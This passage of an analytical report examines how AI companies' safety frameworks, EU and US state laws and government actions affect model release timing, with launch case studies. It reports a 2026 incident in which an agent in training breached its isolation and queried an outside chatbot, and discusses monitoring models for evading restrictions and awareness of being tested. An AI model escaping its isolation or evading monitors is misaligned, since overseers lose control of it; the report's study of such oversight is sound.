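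Microsoft's framework sets out the whole approval process without mentioning the board, which is fairly good evidence that the board has no formal role in launching Microsoft's own models. The omission is weaker evidence about OpenAI's models, which the framework largely leaves out. The companies also have less reason to decide together than they did in 2021. Microsoft now trains rival models and OpenAI can sell through other clouds, so if they decided together, each would give a competitor a say over its launches and a close look at its unreleased work.

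### When a rival has already released something similar

Under a clause from April 2025, OpenAI may relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. According to *OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements* (2025), the company would first confirm that the risks had really changed and "publicly acknowledge that we are making an adjustment". It would also check that the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and would keep its safeguards "at a level more protective". The Decoder also reported that OpenAI would relax its requirements only if overall risk did not rise.

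None of the four big companies has quite the same clause, but all of them compare their models with what is already available. This can have a similar effect, depending on when they make the comparison.

Google measures its thresholds for weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation against a world without generative AI, so a rival's launch can't stop a Google model from reaching one. Google may, however, accept weaker safeguards if other public models are similarly capable and have few safeguards, because it reasons that "the marginal risk added by our external deployment is likely low". It may also judge its security adequate if that security matches what others apply to similar models.

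Google doesn't list rivals' models as a factor when it assesses safeguards against misalignment. This makes sense, because the argument for considering them is that an attacker could use a rival's model instead, but a Google model that deceives its operators adds a new danger even if a competitor's model does the same.

Under Amazon's policy, a model crosses the threshold for weapons only if it provides uplift "beyond other publicly available research or tools". Amazon gives internet search as an example of such a tool but does not say whether a competitor's chatbot would count. If it does, every capable model that others release makes it harder for an Amazon model to cross the threshold, and Amazon would not have to announce a policy change. Microsoft's assessors consider what a model adds "over and above currently available tools and information", which explicitly includes open-weights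 models.

Meta uses two different baselines. To decide which catastrophes belong in its framework, it asks whether somebody could already cause them "without access to general-purpose AI". But when it tests how much a model helps people, the comparison group may use existing AI models. If those models already help a lot, Meta's new model could appear to add little, even though the catastrophe is much easier to cause with either than without AI.

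The companies have a reasonable case for such comparisons. If a dangerous recipe is on the first page of search results, a model's refusal to repeat it protects nobody and may frustrate a chemistry student. Google adds that some safeguards have much less value to society unless the whole industry adopts them. A company that holds back alone would lose customers to a less careful rival, and attackers would use the rival's model.

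The main objection is that small additions can accumulate. Suppose a person with some scientific training has a 2% chance of completing a dangerous project without AI, and a rival's model raises this to 6%. Larch would raise it to 7%, which is five percentage points higher than without AI but only one point higher than with the rival's model. If four more companies then release models that each add another point, the chance reaches 11%, even though each of the five companies that followed the rival would calculate that it had added only one point.

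Even an equally capable model can add risk, because it gives an attacker another set of safeguards to try. If an attacker has a 10% chance of getting past the safeguards on any one model, and the chances are independent, the chance of getting past at least one of five is 41%. A rival may also later repair or withdraw a model that runs on its own computers. Comparing a new model with open weights is safer, because nobody can recall them.

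Comparisons with rivals' models are also unreliable because a company usually knows less about those models than about its own. It can test a competitor's public product, but it may not know what safeguards the competitor has or how well they work. And it has a commercial reason to conclude that the competitor's model is as dangerous as its own.

OpenAI has promised to tell the public when it lowers its requirements. In that respect its clause is stricter than the other four, although it sounds the most permissive because it openly allows the company to lower them. Google and Microsoft make the comparison as an ordinary part of an assessment, so outsiders might never learn that it determined whether a model was launched or delayed.

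### A review before staff use

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, puts the first review much earlier than most of these frameworks do. OpenAI divides a model's life into research, use by staff and release to the public. A model must pass a safety review each time it moves to the next stage, and the review covers both the model and its safeguards, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

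OpenAI's earlier process focused on the decision to deploy, although the company also tested models during development, as it promised in its 2025 *Preparedness Framework*. According to *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the Safety Advisory Group's task was to review reports on a model's abilities and safeguards, then advise OpenAI's leaders on whether the model was safe enough to deploy. By August 2026, OpenAI regarded its original framework, written largely in December 2023, as obsolete for models that can hack on their own (eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*).

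During research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring, because it doesn't yet trust training alone to make a model behave. It trains models without internet access. A central system can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order, even if the researcher's own program has no stop button.

The risk changes when staff start using the model for their work, because it can then reach the internet, the company's Slack messages, its source code and parts of its internal computer systems. Before that happens, OpenAI tests whether the model tries to get around restrictions and whether monitors can follow its behaviour. Some tests replay records of real programming work to see what the model would do. The company also installs the same filters against cyberattacks and biological weapons that the public version will have, and continues to monitor everything the model does, 日本時事新聞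 reports.

Before a public launch, OpenAI runs more tests, publishes a system card and, for its most capable models, brings in outside testers. It also reviews the warnings that monitors raised while staff were using the model. Those warnings don't exist yet when OpenAI decides whether to give staff the model, so that earlier review has to rely on less evidence.

Reviewing a model before staff use it mattered less when models only answered questions. If a chatbot gave an engineer bad code, the engineer could read it and throw it away. A more capable model can work for hours, change code directly and use the company's passwords. If staff begin to use such a model on 1 February and the company launches it on 1 May, a review just before launch would come after three months of exposure. If the company never launches the model, as Anthropic intended with Model 2, that review would never happen.

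Running more copies of a model also increases the risk of harm. OpenAI has used 10,000 agents together on a single mathematical problem. If each took 100 actions and one action in 10,000 was harmful, the agents would take about 100 harmful actions, far more than one person working with one assistant would likely encounter. If the agents also help write the software that trains the next model, a mistake or deliberate sabotage could affect that model too.

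An earlier review slows down researchers and may miss faults that only appear in real work. A company could respond by staging the release internally, giving a few closely watched teams access first and widening access as evidence comes in.

Of the four companies, Google comes closest to OpenAI's approach. Once a model reaches one of its levels for AI research or misalignment, Google requires approval for high-risk internal uses as well as for external release. It doesn't require approval for internal use at the weapons, cyber and manipulation levels, because it considers background checks and access limits enough to stop employees from misusing a model. Meta regularly assesses the risks of internal use and gives summaries to authorities "as appropriate". Its definition of deployment can include use by staff, but Meta says that not every requirement applies to every kind of deployment. Amazon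 and Microsoft test models during training, but their frameworks don't include a separate approval for staff use.

Some dangers arise before OpenAI's first review. On 20 September 2026, an agent in training found a flaw in its isolation and sent questions to an outside chatbot. Monitors noticed within 15 minutes, but staff took about another two and a half hours to stop the work. The model was in the research stage, before either review, so only its isolation and the monitors could have limited the harm.

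OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published eight days after that incident, argues for an even earlier check, in which developers would have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally these would be safety cases, which are detailed, evidence-based arguments about risk like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI says it is working towards this goal, and its guidelines are an early version. The UK AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) also warns that risks now arise earlier, during development, and that several existing practices have not kept up.

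### What a published promise can prove

A framework is good evidence of what a company promised and when. If it names a decision-maker, as Meta's does, readers also know whom to ask when something goes wrong. The framework constrains the company because employees can point to it when a manager wants to skip a test, and journalists and regulators can compare it with what happened.

The text of a policy can't show that the company followed it. A company could run every required test but choose easy ones, or an executive could approve a report without reading it closely. Published test results help, but the company chooses what to include. Microsoft provides for internal audits, board oversight and anonymous staff complaints. These may uncover a breach, but the public might not hear about it.

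Someone outside the company would need to see its records and talk to its staff to check who can use a model internally and whether anyone reads the monitors' warnings. Most outside testers have so far worked with a model through the same kind of connection that customers use, which reveals little about either. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) recommends that developers give independent evaluators access similar to an employee's. The evaluators would work continuously and publish detailed reports at least every three months.

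Some promises are also so flexible that a breach would be hard to prove. Google conducts its risk management "as appropriate", and can skip the full assessment for a low-risk release to a small number of trusted testers if its governance function agrees. Such exceptions are sensible, since a release to twenty people is less risky than a release to a billion. But an outsider who learned that Google had skipped an assessment could not easily tell whether it had broken its own rules.

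A launch that followed a company's rules was not necessarily affected by them. If every model Microsoft tested received a low or medium rating, the company would have complied fully with its framework without ever having to delay a launch because of it.

Companies can also change their policies. Microsoft publishes important revisions within 30 days of adopting them, so it can launch a model under new rules before the public can read them. An investigator checking whether a company followed its policy therefore needs the version that applied on the day of the decision, which may not be the one on the company's website at the time.

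## What the law requires before a launch

A company can change its own safety policy at any time, but the law now requires some of what these policies promise. The European Union's AI Act and California's SB 53 regulate the largest models. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and an Illinois law follows in the same year, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). The European, Californian and New York laws require a company to assess a model's dangers and tell the public or an authority about them, but they don't require a permit before release.

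| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Duties since 2 August 2025; enforcement since 2 August 2026 | Since 1 January 2026 | From 1 January 2027 |
| Training compute | Above 10^25 operations for the strictest duties | Above 10^26 operations | Above 10^26 operations |
| Due before or at release | Notice during development; assessment and reduction of serious risks | Published framework; transparency report | Registration; published framework; transparency report |
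| Who receives it | The European Commission's AI Office | The public; the state's Office of Emergency Services for incidents and internal use | The public; the state's Department of Financial Services |
| What companies may withhold | Most information stays between the company and the AI Office | Trade secrets and details that would endanger security or public safety | The same as in California |
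| Use by staff | Few duties if the company never sells the model | Risk summaries every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the company sets | Risk summaries every three months, unless the department agrees otherwise |
| Maximum penalty | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

### Europe's early notice

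The EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began in 2025, but the Commission could not investigate, order changes or impose fines until 2 August 2026 (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes in any model that took more than 10^25 operations to train. Their developers must assess and reduce serious risks, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents.

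Under European Commission guidance, developers must notify the Commission when they know they are building one of the most advanced models. The EU's AI Act gives them at most two weeks to do so. A company plans its chips and data before training, so it usually knows well before training ends.

A voluntary code of practice sets out how to comply, and the Commission reports that most of the relevant developers have signed it. Microsoft, Google and Amazon signed in 2025. The signatories agreed to send the AI Office a report on each model's risks and safeguards by the time they put the model on the market. Meta refused to sign, so it must show in some other way that it meets the same legal duties.

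The AI Office doesn't have to approve that report before the launch. According to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, the office's powers escalate, starting with requests for documents. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) explains that the office can also obtain access to a model to test it and require the developer to reduce a risk. Under the Act, the Commission can have a model withdrawn from the European market. A company can therefore launch on weak evidence, but it risks having to change or withdraw the model later.

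### California and New York

SB 53 makes the companies' frontier safety frameworks enforceable. The law (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) requires a developer to publish a framework and comply with it if the developer has a model above the compute threshold and more than $500 million in annual revenue. All four companies earn far more than that. If one of them has such a model and skips a test it committed to in its framework, California's Attorney General can sue.

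The framework must address catastrophic risks, meaning risks that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Companies may leave out the risk from information a model provides if people can already find it in a source other than an AI model. SB 53 is stricter here than some of the companies' own rules. Google's, for example, allow weaker safeguards when rivals' models are similarly capable.

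The developer must also publish a transparency report "before, or concurrently with" deploying a new model. The report summarises the developer's risk assessments, their results and how outside evaluators were involved. A system card can serve as the report, and the developer can publish it on launch day, so outsiders may have no time to object. They may also have no time to object to changes to a framework, because a company has 30 days to publish them.

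Deployment means making a model available to a third party, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate it, so the report can be due at the start of a staged release. Google gave Gemini 4 Carbon to selected cyber defenders on 28 October 2026 and to everyone else on 10 November. If training Carbon took more than 10^26 operations and the defenders were using it for real work, the report was due on 28 October.

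In California, use by a company's own staff doesn't count as deployment. Large developers send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from internal use, normally every three months. Anthropic used its Model 2 heavily but did not plan to sell it. A model like that would not need a public transparency report, but it would belong in these confidential summaries if it was above the threshold.

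New York's final law, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed on 27 March 2026, closely follows California's. The law firm Davis Polk notes that companies must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. Before developing, deploying or operating a frontier model, a large developer must register with the state and disclose its owners. This is the only New York duty that a company must complete before it starts work, and it involves no judgement about the model.

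California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have barred companies from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. New York's original bill contained a similar ban, but neither state's current law does. An analysis for the California State Assembly called SB 53 "very light-touch" and much narrower than the vetoed bill. New York's amendment also cut the maximum penalties from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

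The two states' fines are small for companies of this size. Microsoft's revenue in the quarter to 30 September was around $90 billion, or about $1 million every 90 seconds. The threat of a lawsuit and bad publicity probably matters more than the fine in those states. A European fine of 3% of Microsoft's yearly turnover would be roughly $11 billion, which could easily outweigh the profit from launching a month early.

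### A model between the thresholds

The pre-training of Microsoft's MAI-Base-2 took an estimated 2.4 × 10^25 operations, which is above the European threshold and below the American ones.

If Microsoft used its chips at a steady rate, the MAI-Base-2 training run passed 10^25 operations after about 16 of its 38 days. Microsoft would have known from its plans that it would. If Microsoft intends to sell the model in Europe, the Commission should have heard about it weeks before the public did on 15 October. Microsoft must also assess the model's systemic risks and apply its own framework.

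In California, a product built on MAI-Base-2 would not need a transparency report unless post-training brought its total training compute above 10^26 operations. SB 53 counts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as pre-training, so Microsoft would have to add 7.6 × 10^25 operations, more than three times the compute used in pre-training.

In reinforcement learning, generating a token takes about two operations per active parameter, and training on it takes six more. That is 6.4 × 10^11 operations per token for a model with 80 billion active parameters. Microsoft would have to generate and train on roughly 120 trillion tokens to reach California's threshold, compared with 50 trillion in pre-training. This is unlikely in a single round of post-training, but later rounds on the same model add to the total compute, so a successor could cross the threshold without new pre-training.

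European rules also count the computation used in post-training, and it could affect a model's legal status sooner there. MAI-Base-1 took about 7.0 × 10^24 operations to train, so another 3 × 10^24 in post-training would bring a model built on it up to the European threshold of 10^25.

Other models probably fall between the thresholds too. Meta's Behemoth would have taken about 5 × 10^25 operations to train if it processed 30 trillion tokens. Amazon's Ergo, with 55 billion active parameters, would pass the European threshold at about 30 trillion training tokens and the Californian one at about 300 trillion. Amazon hasn't published Ergo's token count, but 300 trillion would be six times as many as Microsoft used for MAI-Base-2.

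SB 53 requires no transparency report for a model trained with 10^26 operations or fewer, and even leading companies often release models below that level. Anthropic says in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 were below it, though it publishes system cards anyway.

Better training methods will widen this gap. If Microsoft had used its older method to build a model as good as MAI-Base-2, California's law would have applied to that model, solely because the older method is less efficient.

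Compute is still a convenient threshold because a company can calculate it before training and so know which rules will apply. Nobody can measure a model's dangerous abilities until the model exists. But a threshold of 10^26 operations no longer separates the most capable models from the rest. California's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027 whether to change the definition, and any change would then require legislation.

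### Whether the US government can delay a launch

Federal agencies test some models before release, but no federal statute requires companies to take part. In August 2024, the Commerce Department's AI centre signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to new models before launch. The centre is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). According to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), a recent request that its officials report informally to a White House office raised concerns about the centre's independence.

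In June 2026, President Trump signed *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), an executive order that instructs agencies to develop a classified benchmark for models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Their developers can then volunteer to give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive the model. CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* reports that a leaked draft had set the period at 90 days.

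Giving government testers 30 days of access may not delay the launch at all if they work while the company finishes its own tests. If they start only when the model is otherwise ready, the partners and the public both wait longer. The law firm Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) suggested that developers consider allowing for the 30 days in their release schedules.

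The order states that nothing in that section authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". This doesn't stop the government from using other powers. On 12 June, ten days after the order, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which removed them from public access, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

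Two weeks later, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only as a limited preview. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company had planned an open launch but changed the plan "at the request of the US government". Stan (2026) reported in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* that the government wanted to approve access customer by customer. The administration cleared a broad launch by 8 July, so the public waited at least 12 days longer than OpenAI had intended.

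The Center for American Progress argues that these steps amount to a licensing system that is "voluntary" in name only. The center is an advocacy group that criticizes the administration, but the main evidence comes from OpenAI and Altman, who had no obvious reason to invent the request. It is less clear why OpenAI agreed. The center points out that OpenAI had just seen what happened to Anthropic, but the company may also have shared the government's concerns. The center accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate.

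The administration finalised its voluntary testing framework in August. Rozen (2026) reported in *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* that a White House official did not immediately explain what the tests would measure or how the government would report the results. The framework was still secret in mid-October, when Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders did not know which models it covered. The secrecy also makes it hard to tell whether the government holds all companies to the same standard.

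Two pending bills, the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, could give such interventions a stronger legal basis. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to let the president restrict a model temporarily, if the government discloses the decision and the company can challenge it in court.

### Reporting a danger and leaking a secret

SB 53 protects some employees who report dangers, but not those who leak to the press. Its new protections cover employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, and apply only at companies that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. Employees at those companies can also report dangers from smaller models.

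These employees may report concerns to the state Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with authority to investigate. They need reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken SB 53 or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide an internal channel for anonymous reports and send monthly updates to the person who made the report.

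If an employee shows that a report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway.

The people who told the Washington Post about the shortened tests of GPT-4o feared retaliation. SB 53 would now protect a tester in their position who took a qualifying complaint to the Attorney General, but not one who went to the Post. A complaint about a one-week test might not qualify, because such a test doesn't break the law unless the company's framework promised something more thorough.

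The employees who revealed the reported sizes of Olympus and MAI-1 had an even weaker case for protection. A parameter count doesn't expose a danger or a crime, but it may be a trade secret, and an employer could dismiss or sue the person who disclosed it. Federal trade-secret law gives immunity to people who reveal a secret solely to report a suspected violation, but they must tell a government official or a lawyer in confidence, not a reporter.

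Employees outside safety teams can still rely on California's general whistleblower law if they report illegal conduct. But Microsoft and Amazon are based in Washington State, so California employment law may not protect many of their engineers. Davis Polk notes that New York's RAISE Act has no whistleblower protections.

European law gives whistleblowers more protection. Since August 2026, the EU's whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act, and it can protect people who go public. They must usually have reported the breach to an authority first and received no adequate response in time, but they can go straight to the press if they have good reason to believe the public is in imminent danger.

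These rules may also affect what the public hears. An American employee with a serious safety concern has a legal reason to tell officials, who must keep much of it confidential. Someone who complains to a reporter about a weak or late model has no legally protected channel to use instead. Press reports could therefore continue to leave out safety problems even if employees report them to officials more often.

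### What the filings have shown

The public has so far learned little about launch dates from the mandatory filings. Anyone can read the companies' frameworks and system cards, but companies were publishing such documents before 2026 and would probably have published many of these without the laws. Microsoft, Google and Meta issued new frameworks within four months of SB 53 taking effect, while Amazon's is older. SB 53 requires a yearly review but an update only "as appropriate", so Amazon's older framework isn't necessarily a breach. Amazon also may not have a model above the threshold.

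Meta's disclosures about Muse Spark's awareness of being tested come closest to what a transparency report should achieve. But Meta hasn't said how much compute Muse Spark took, and SB 53 doesn't require it to. So outsiders can't tell whether Meta had to publish those disclosures or chose to.

The filings most likely to reveal a delay are confidential. California exempts incident reports, employees' reports and summaries of internal use from its public records law. The European Commission says that the AI Office has received information from developers and held talks with them to improve how they assess and reduce risks. This suggests the EU's law may have changed some safety reviews, but the Commission has an interest in showing that its rules work, and it gives no example of a launch that changed.

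More information should follow in January 2027, when California must begin publishing yearly summaries of incidents and employee reports. The state will combine and anonymise them, so readers won't learn which company was involved. New York will publish a list of the large developers that have registered, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428*. Its Attorney General has a new enforcement unit, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, but the penalty for failing to register is only $1,000 a day. If Microsoft or Amazon is missing from the list, the most likely explanation will be that the company doesn't believe it has trained a model using more than 10^26 operations.

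## How safety review and release dates met in particular launches

Official filings contain little about timing, so the best evidence on whether safety review affects when a model is released comes from launches whose steps outsiders can date. The table groups eight launches and one training halt by what happened to the review.

| Case | Dates | What is known about the review | Group |
|---|---|---|---|
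| GPT-4 in Bing, India (Microsoft) | 2022 | No clearance from the joint board with OpenAI | Bypassed |
| WizardLM-2 (Microsoft) | April 2024, withdrawn within hours | Researchers missed a required test | Bypassed |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 25 March 2025 | Google said it had tested the model; model card 22 days later | Published late |
| Grok 4 on Azure (Microsoft as host) | Limited preview planned in August 2025, wider access in late September | Internal testers reportedly found serious problems in July | Narrowed, probably delayed |
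| Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | Partners 30 September 2026, public 13 October | Safety report dated October | Narrowed |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (Google) | Defenders 28 October 2026, public 10 November | More work on safeguards between the two dates | Narrowed, possibly delayed |
| OpenAI's halt in training | 20 September to 1 October 2026 | A model in training got past its isolation | Development delayed |
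| Muse Wonder (Meta) | October 2026 | Effect on the date unknown | Too little known |
| Ergo (Amazon) | 1 December 2026, with open weights | Effect on the date unknown | Too little known |

### GPT-4 in Bing before its launch

In 2022, Microsoft tested GPT-4 on Bing users in India who did not know which model they were talking to. Microsoft stated in October 2023 that its joint board with OpenAI must review the most capable models before release, but the rule may have been worded differently a year earlier.

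In February 2023, just after Microsoft launched a Bing chatbot in the United States, users found that it could turn hostile. Semafor reported that testers in India had complained about the same behaviour the year before on one of Microsoft's own forums. The bot had told one user that she was "irrelevant and doomed". Another user wrote that Microsoft should remove the bot or fix it completely. The customer service representative who replied did not seem to know what the complaint was about.

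Mikhail Parakhin, who ran Microsoft's web services, said the chatbot, code-named Sydney, had run in several markets for a year with "literally zero negative feedback of this type". He later acknowledged that his team had missed some cases. In a statement to Semafor that didn't mention GPT-4, Microsoft said it had begun testing a chat feature "based on earlier models in India in late 2020".

The complaints show that a warning reached Microsoft months before the American launch and that nobody with the power to act on it noticed. They do not prove that GPT-4 wrote the hostile replies, because Sydney had also run on older models. Even if a board had approved the test, the company would still have lost the information it produced. Microsoft could also have learned from an earlier failure in 2016, when it took down a Twitter chatbot within a day because the bot had started using racist language.

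More details emerged in April 2026, when The New Yorker published an investigation based on more than 100 interviews and on internal documents. Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* summarises the findings. OpenAI had reportedly advised against the test, and Microsoft went ahead without the board's clearance. Tasha McCauley, then a member of OpenAI's board of directors, learned of it informally after a board meeting in which Sam Altman had not mentioned it. Jacob Hilton, a researcher, said the breach had been "kind of completely ignored".

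Microsoft's spokesperson Frank Shaw first told the New York Times that the Indian tests had not involved GPT-4, but the company later confirmed that they had. The use of GPT-4 is therefore well supported, because Microsoft had first denied it and had no reason to invent it. It is less certain who knew. The New Yorker reported both that OpenAI advised against the tests and that OpenAI's leaders were not told at the time. These reports can both be true if the advice came from more junior staff, but outsiders can't tell who gave it.

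The test also means that some members of the public were almost certainly using a version of GPT-4 while OpenAI was still testing it. OpenAI finished training the model in August 2022 and launched it in March 2023, and the six months of testing in between have become a standard example of careful review.

Trials help developers find faults, but the people in a trial face the same faults as later customers, and in this case they had not agreed to look for them. Microsoft could have argued that a small trial in one country was not a release. A rule that applies only to "release" lets a company decide when a trial is large enough to count as one.

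### WizardLM-2 and the limits of withdrawal

In April 2024, a Beijing-based group in Microsoft Research Asia published WizardLM-2, a family of open-weights models that could write text, suggest code and solve some mathematics problems. An employee told The Information that Microsoft's Deployment Safety Board had to approve any model before it was published, according to the report quoted in Slashdot's *Microsoft Takes Down AI Model Published by Beijing-Based Researchers* (2024). The board tested, for example, whether a model could produce violent or disturbing content.

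Microsoft removed WizardLM-2 within hours of its release. The researchers wrote on Twitter that they had "accidentally missed" the required test for toxic language. They promised to finish it quickly and release the model again.

The evidence for this case is unusually good because the researchers who made the mistake described it in public the same day. They plausibly skipped the test by accident, since they had not released a model for months and said they were unfamiliar with the new process. They also gained little by skipping a test that would probably have taken days, and they drew attention to the omission themselves.

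After the withdrawal, new users could no longer get the model from Microsoft, companies that wanted Microsoft's backing had a reason not to build on it, and other research groups inside the company learned that the rule would be enforced. But users had already downloaded the weights and reposted them, as 404 Media reported that month, and anyone with a copy could share it. Microsoft could neither add safeguards to those copies nor see who was using them.

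The missed test probably did little harm. The largest WizardLM-2 model was a modified version of one that the French company Mistral had already published, so its abilities were not much beyond what people could already download. The case matters more because it exposed a weakness in Microsoft's procedure. Microsoft had a written rule but relied on its researchers to remember it, and nothing stopped a group of them from publishing a model without the test. A technical lock, such as an account that cannot upload weights until the board has approved them, would have prevented the mistake.

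### Gemini 2.5 Pro's missing model card

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro as an experimental model on 25 March 2025, first to paying subscribers and developers, then to free users a few days later. It was one of the strongest models available at the time. Google had published version 2.0 of its frontier safety framework seven weeks earlier, according to the dates Google DeepMind lists. In 2023, Google had promised the White House that it would publish reports on significant new models, including their safety evaluations, but the promise had no deadline.

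Google launched the model without a model card. In early April, Tulsee Doshi, who led product work on Gemini, told TechCrunch that Google had already done safety testing and red teaming. She said that it had not published a card because the release was experimental, and that it would publish one when the model became generally available. Google published a short card on 16 April, 22 days after the launch. Peter Wildeford, a policy researcher, told TechCrunch that the card contained very little information and had arrived weeks too late. Other critics pointed out that it did not mention Google's own framework.

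Google's full technical report, *Gemini 2.5* (2025), is dated 17 June, 84 days after the launch and the same day Google made the model generally available. It reports that the model had reached an early-warning level for help with cyberattacks, but not the capability threshold itself. Outside experts would have wanted to examine a result like this while the model was new.

In August 2025, some 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking the commitments it had made at the Seoul summit. Google replied that it was keeping them. The commitments did not require a model card on launch day, which supports Google's position. But companies had also promised to be transparent about how they applied their frameworks, and millions of people could use the model before Google had explained anything.

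None of this shows that the review itself was late. If Doshi's account is right, Google tested first and published afterwards. A late card could mean that the tests were unfinished at launch, that staff had the results but hadn't written them up, or that Google preferred to wait. Outsiders couldn't tell which explanation was correct, which is a large part of the reason to publish on time.

Google's defence relied heavily on calling the model "experimental". The label was fair warning to expect faults, but it did not affect how many people could misuse the model. California's law now bases the date on when outsiders get access, so the label would be a weaker excuse for a model above the law's compute threshold.

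xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, was slower than Google to issue a model card. It launched Grok 4 on 9 July 2025 and dated the card 20 August, 42 days later.

### Microsoft as the host of Grok 4

Microsoft also had to decide whether to sell Grok 4 to Azure customers. This was an unusual position because Microsoft had not built the model, and its frontier safety framework mostly doesn't cover other companies' models.

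Earlier in 2025, Microsoft had been quick to offer other developers' models. Its engineers put DeepSeek's R1 on Azure in record time, and the company added Grok 3 for its developer conference in May, where Musk appeared with Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella. In July, the Grok chatbot posted pro-Hitler statements on X, days before xAI introduced Grok 4.

Harikrishnan (2025) reports in *Microsoft Slows Rollout of Elon Musk’s Grok 4 AI Model* that Microsoft's security staff spent July red teaming Grok 4 and found serious problems. By 9 August, Microsoft was preparing a private preview for a few business customers and had set no date for a wider launch. The account relies on unnamed people, and Microsoft had not confirmed the findings.

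xAI's *Grok 4 model card* (2025) gives some indirect support. xAI wrote that its highest concern was the model's "expert-level biology capabilities", which significantly exceeded those of human experts. It rated Grok 4's ability to carry out complete cyberattacks below that of a human professional, and it had not tested radiological or nuclear risks. xAI had also added instructions to the model, on top of its safety training, to reduce undesirable behaviour. But the card doesn't show what Microsoft's testers found in July, and their worries may have been about offensive text more than biology.

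Microsoft opened Grok 4 to Azure customers in late September 2025, about 12 weeks after xAI launched it and made it available to outside developers. Grok 3 reached Azure in May, about 13 weeks after xAI announced it in February but about six weeks after xAI opened it to developers. Counting from developer access, Microsoft took longer with Grok 4, which fits the report, although two models are too few to establish its normal pace.

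If the report is right, this is one of the clearer cases of review affecting a release at the four companies. Microsoft restricted access because of what the testers found. There was also the usual commercial pressure, since Microsoft wants Azure to offer many companies' models and xAI wanted access to Azure's business customers.

Microsoft's caution protected its own customers but did little for anyone else, because xAI sold Grok 4 directly throughout. Protecting its reputation would have been reason enough for Microsoft to wait after the July scandal, even if the model had posed no wider danger. Delaying a hosted model is also easier for Microsoft than delaying one of its own, because it has other models to sell in the meantime.

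### Argon and Carbon

Google's two big launches of autumn 2026 followed almost the same schedule. *Gemini 4 Argon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) announced Argon on 30 September. Approved cybersecurity partners got the model first, and Google opened it to developers, businesses and consumers on 13 October. Google gave Carbon to some defenders on 28 October and released it widely on 10 November.

The early users belonged to Google's Fairwind programme, which includes governments, healthcare providers and telecommunications companies. Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* describes the purpose as giving defenders a head start, because a model that helps them find and repair security holes could help attackers exploit the same holes. Members undergo a background check, may give access only to their security teams, and must log their use. Only some of the programme's more than 650 partners got Carbon at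 first.

A head start like this can help defenders even when the safeguards do not change. Suppose a model can find 100 serious flaws in software hospitals use. If defenders fix 60 in the first two weeks, attackers who later get the same model have 40 left to find. The benefit depends on how quickly organisations install the fixes, and many take longer than two weeks.

Carbon's test results explain why Google was careful. *Gemini 4 Carbon tops AI rankings, and cyber defenders get it first* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the model scored 88.2% on SEC-bench Pro, which measures how well a model finds real security flaws, and 54.8% on ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can tell if a flaw is exploitable. Google measured these scores without the safeguards planned for the public product, so they indicate what someone who got past them might achieve.

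On 28 October, Google said it was taking part in the US government's voluntary pre-release testing and wanted to adjust Carbon's safeguards further, according to Cornelißen's *Gemini 4 Carbon: erst für Cyber-Verteidiger* (2026). Franzen's *Google unveils Gemini 4 Carbon, retaking the world's no. 1 spot* (2026) reports that Google promised general access "as soon as possible" after collecting feedback. By 10 November, 13 days later, there were two versions. The public got one with more safeguards, and Franzen noted that a specialised cyber version with fewer stayed inside Fairwind.

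Google's explanation is credible up to a point, since the company announced further work on safeguards in advance and then released a more restricted version to the public. But Google hasn't shown that the defenders or the government found a problem, or said which safeguards its engineers changed as a result. It may have planned the two versions from the start.

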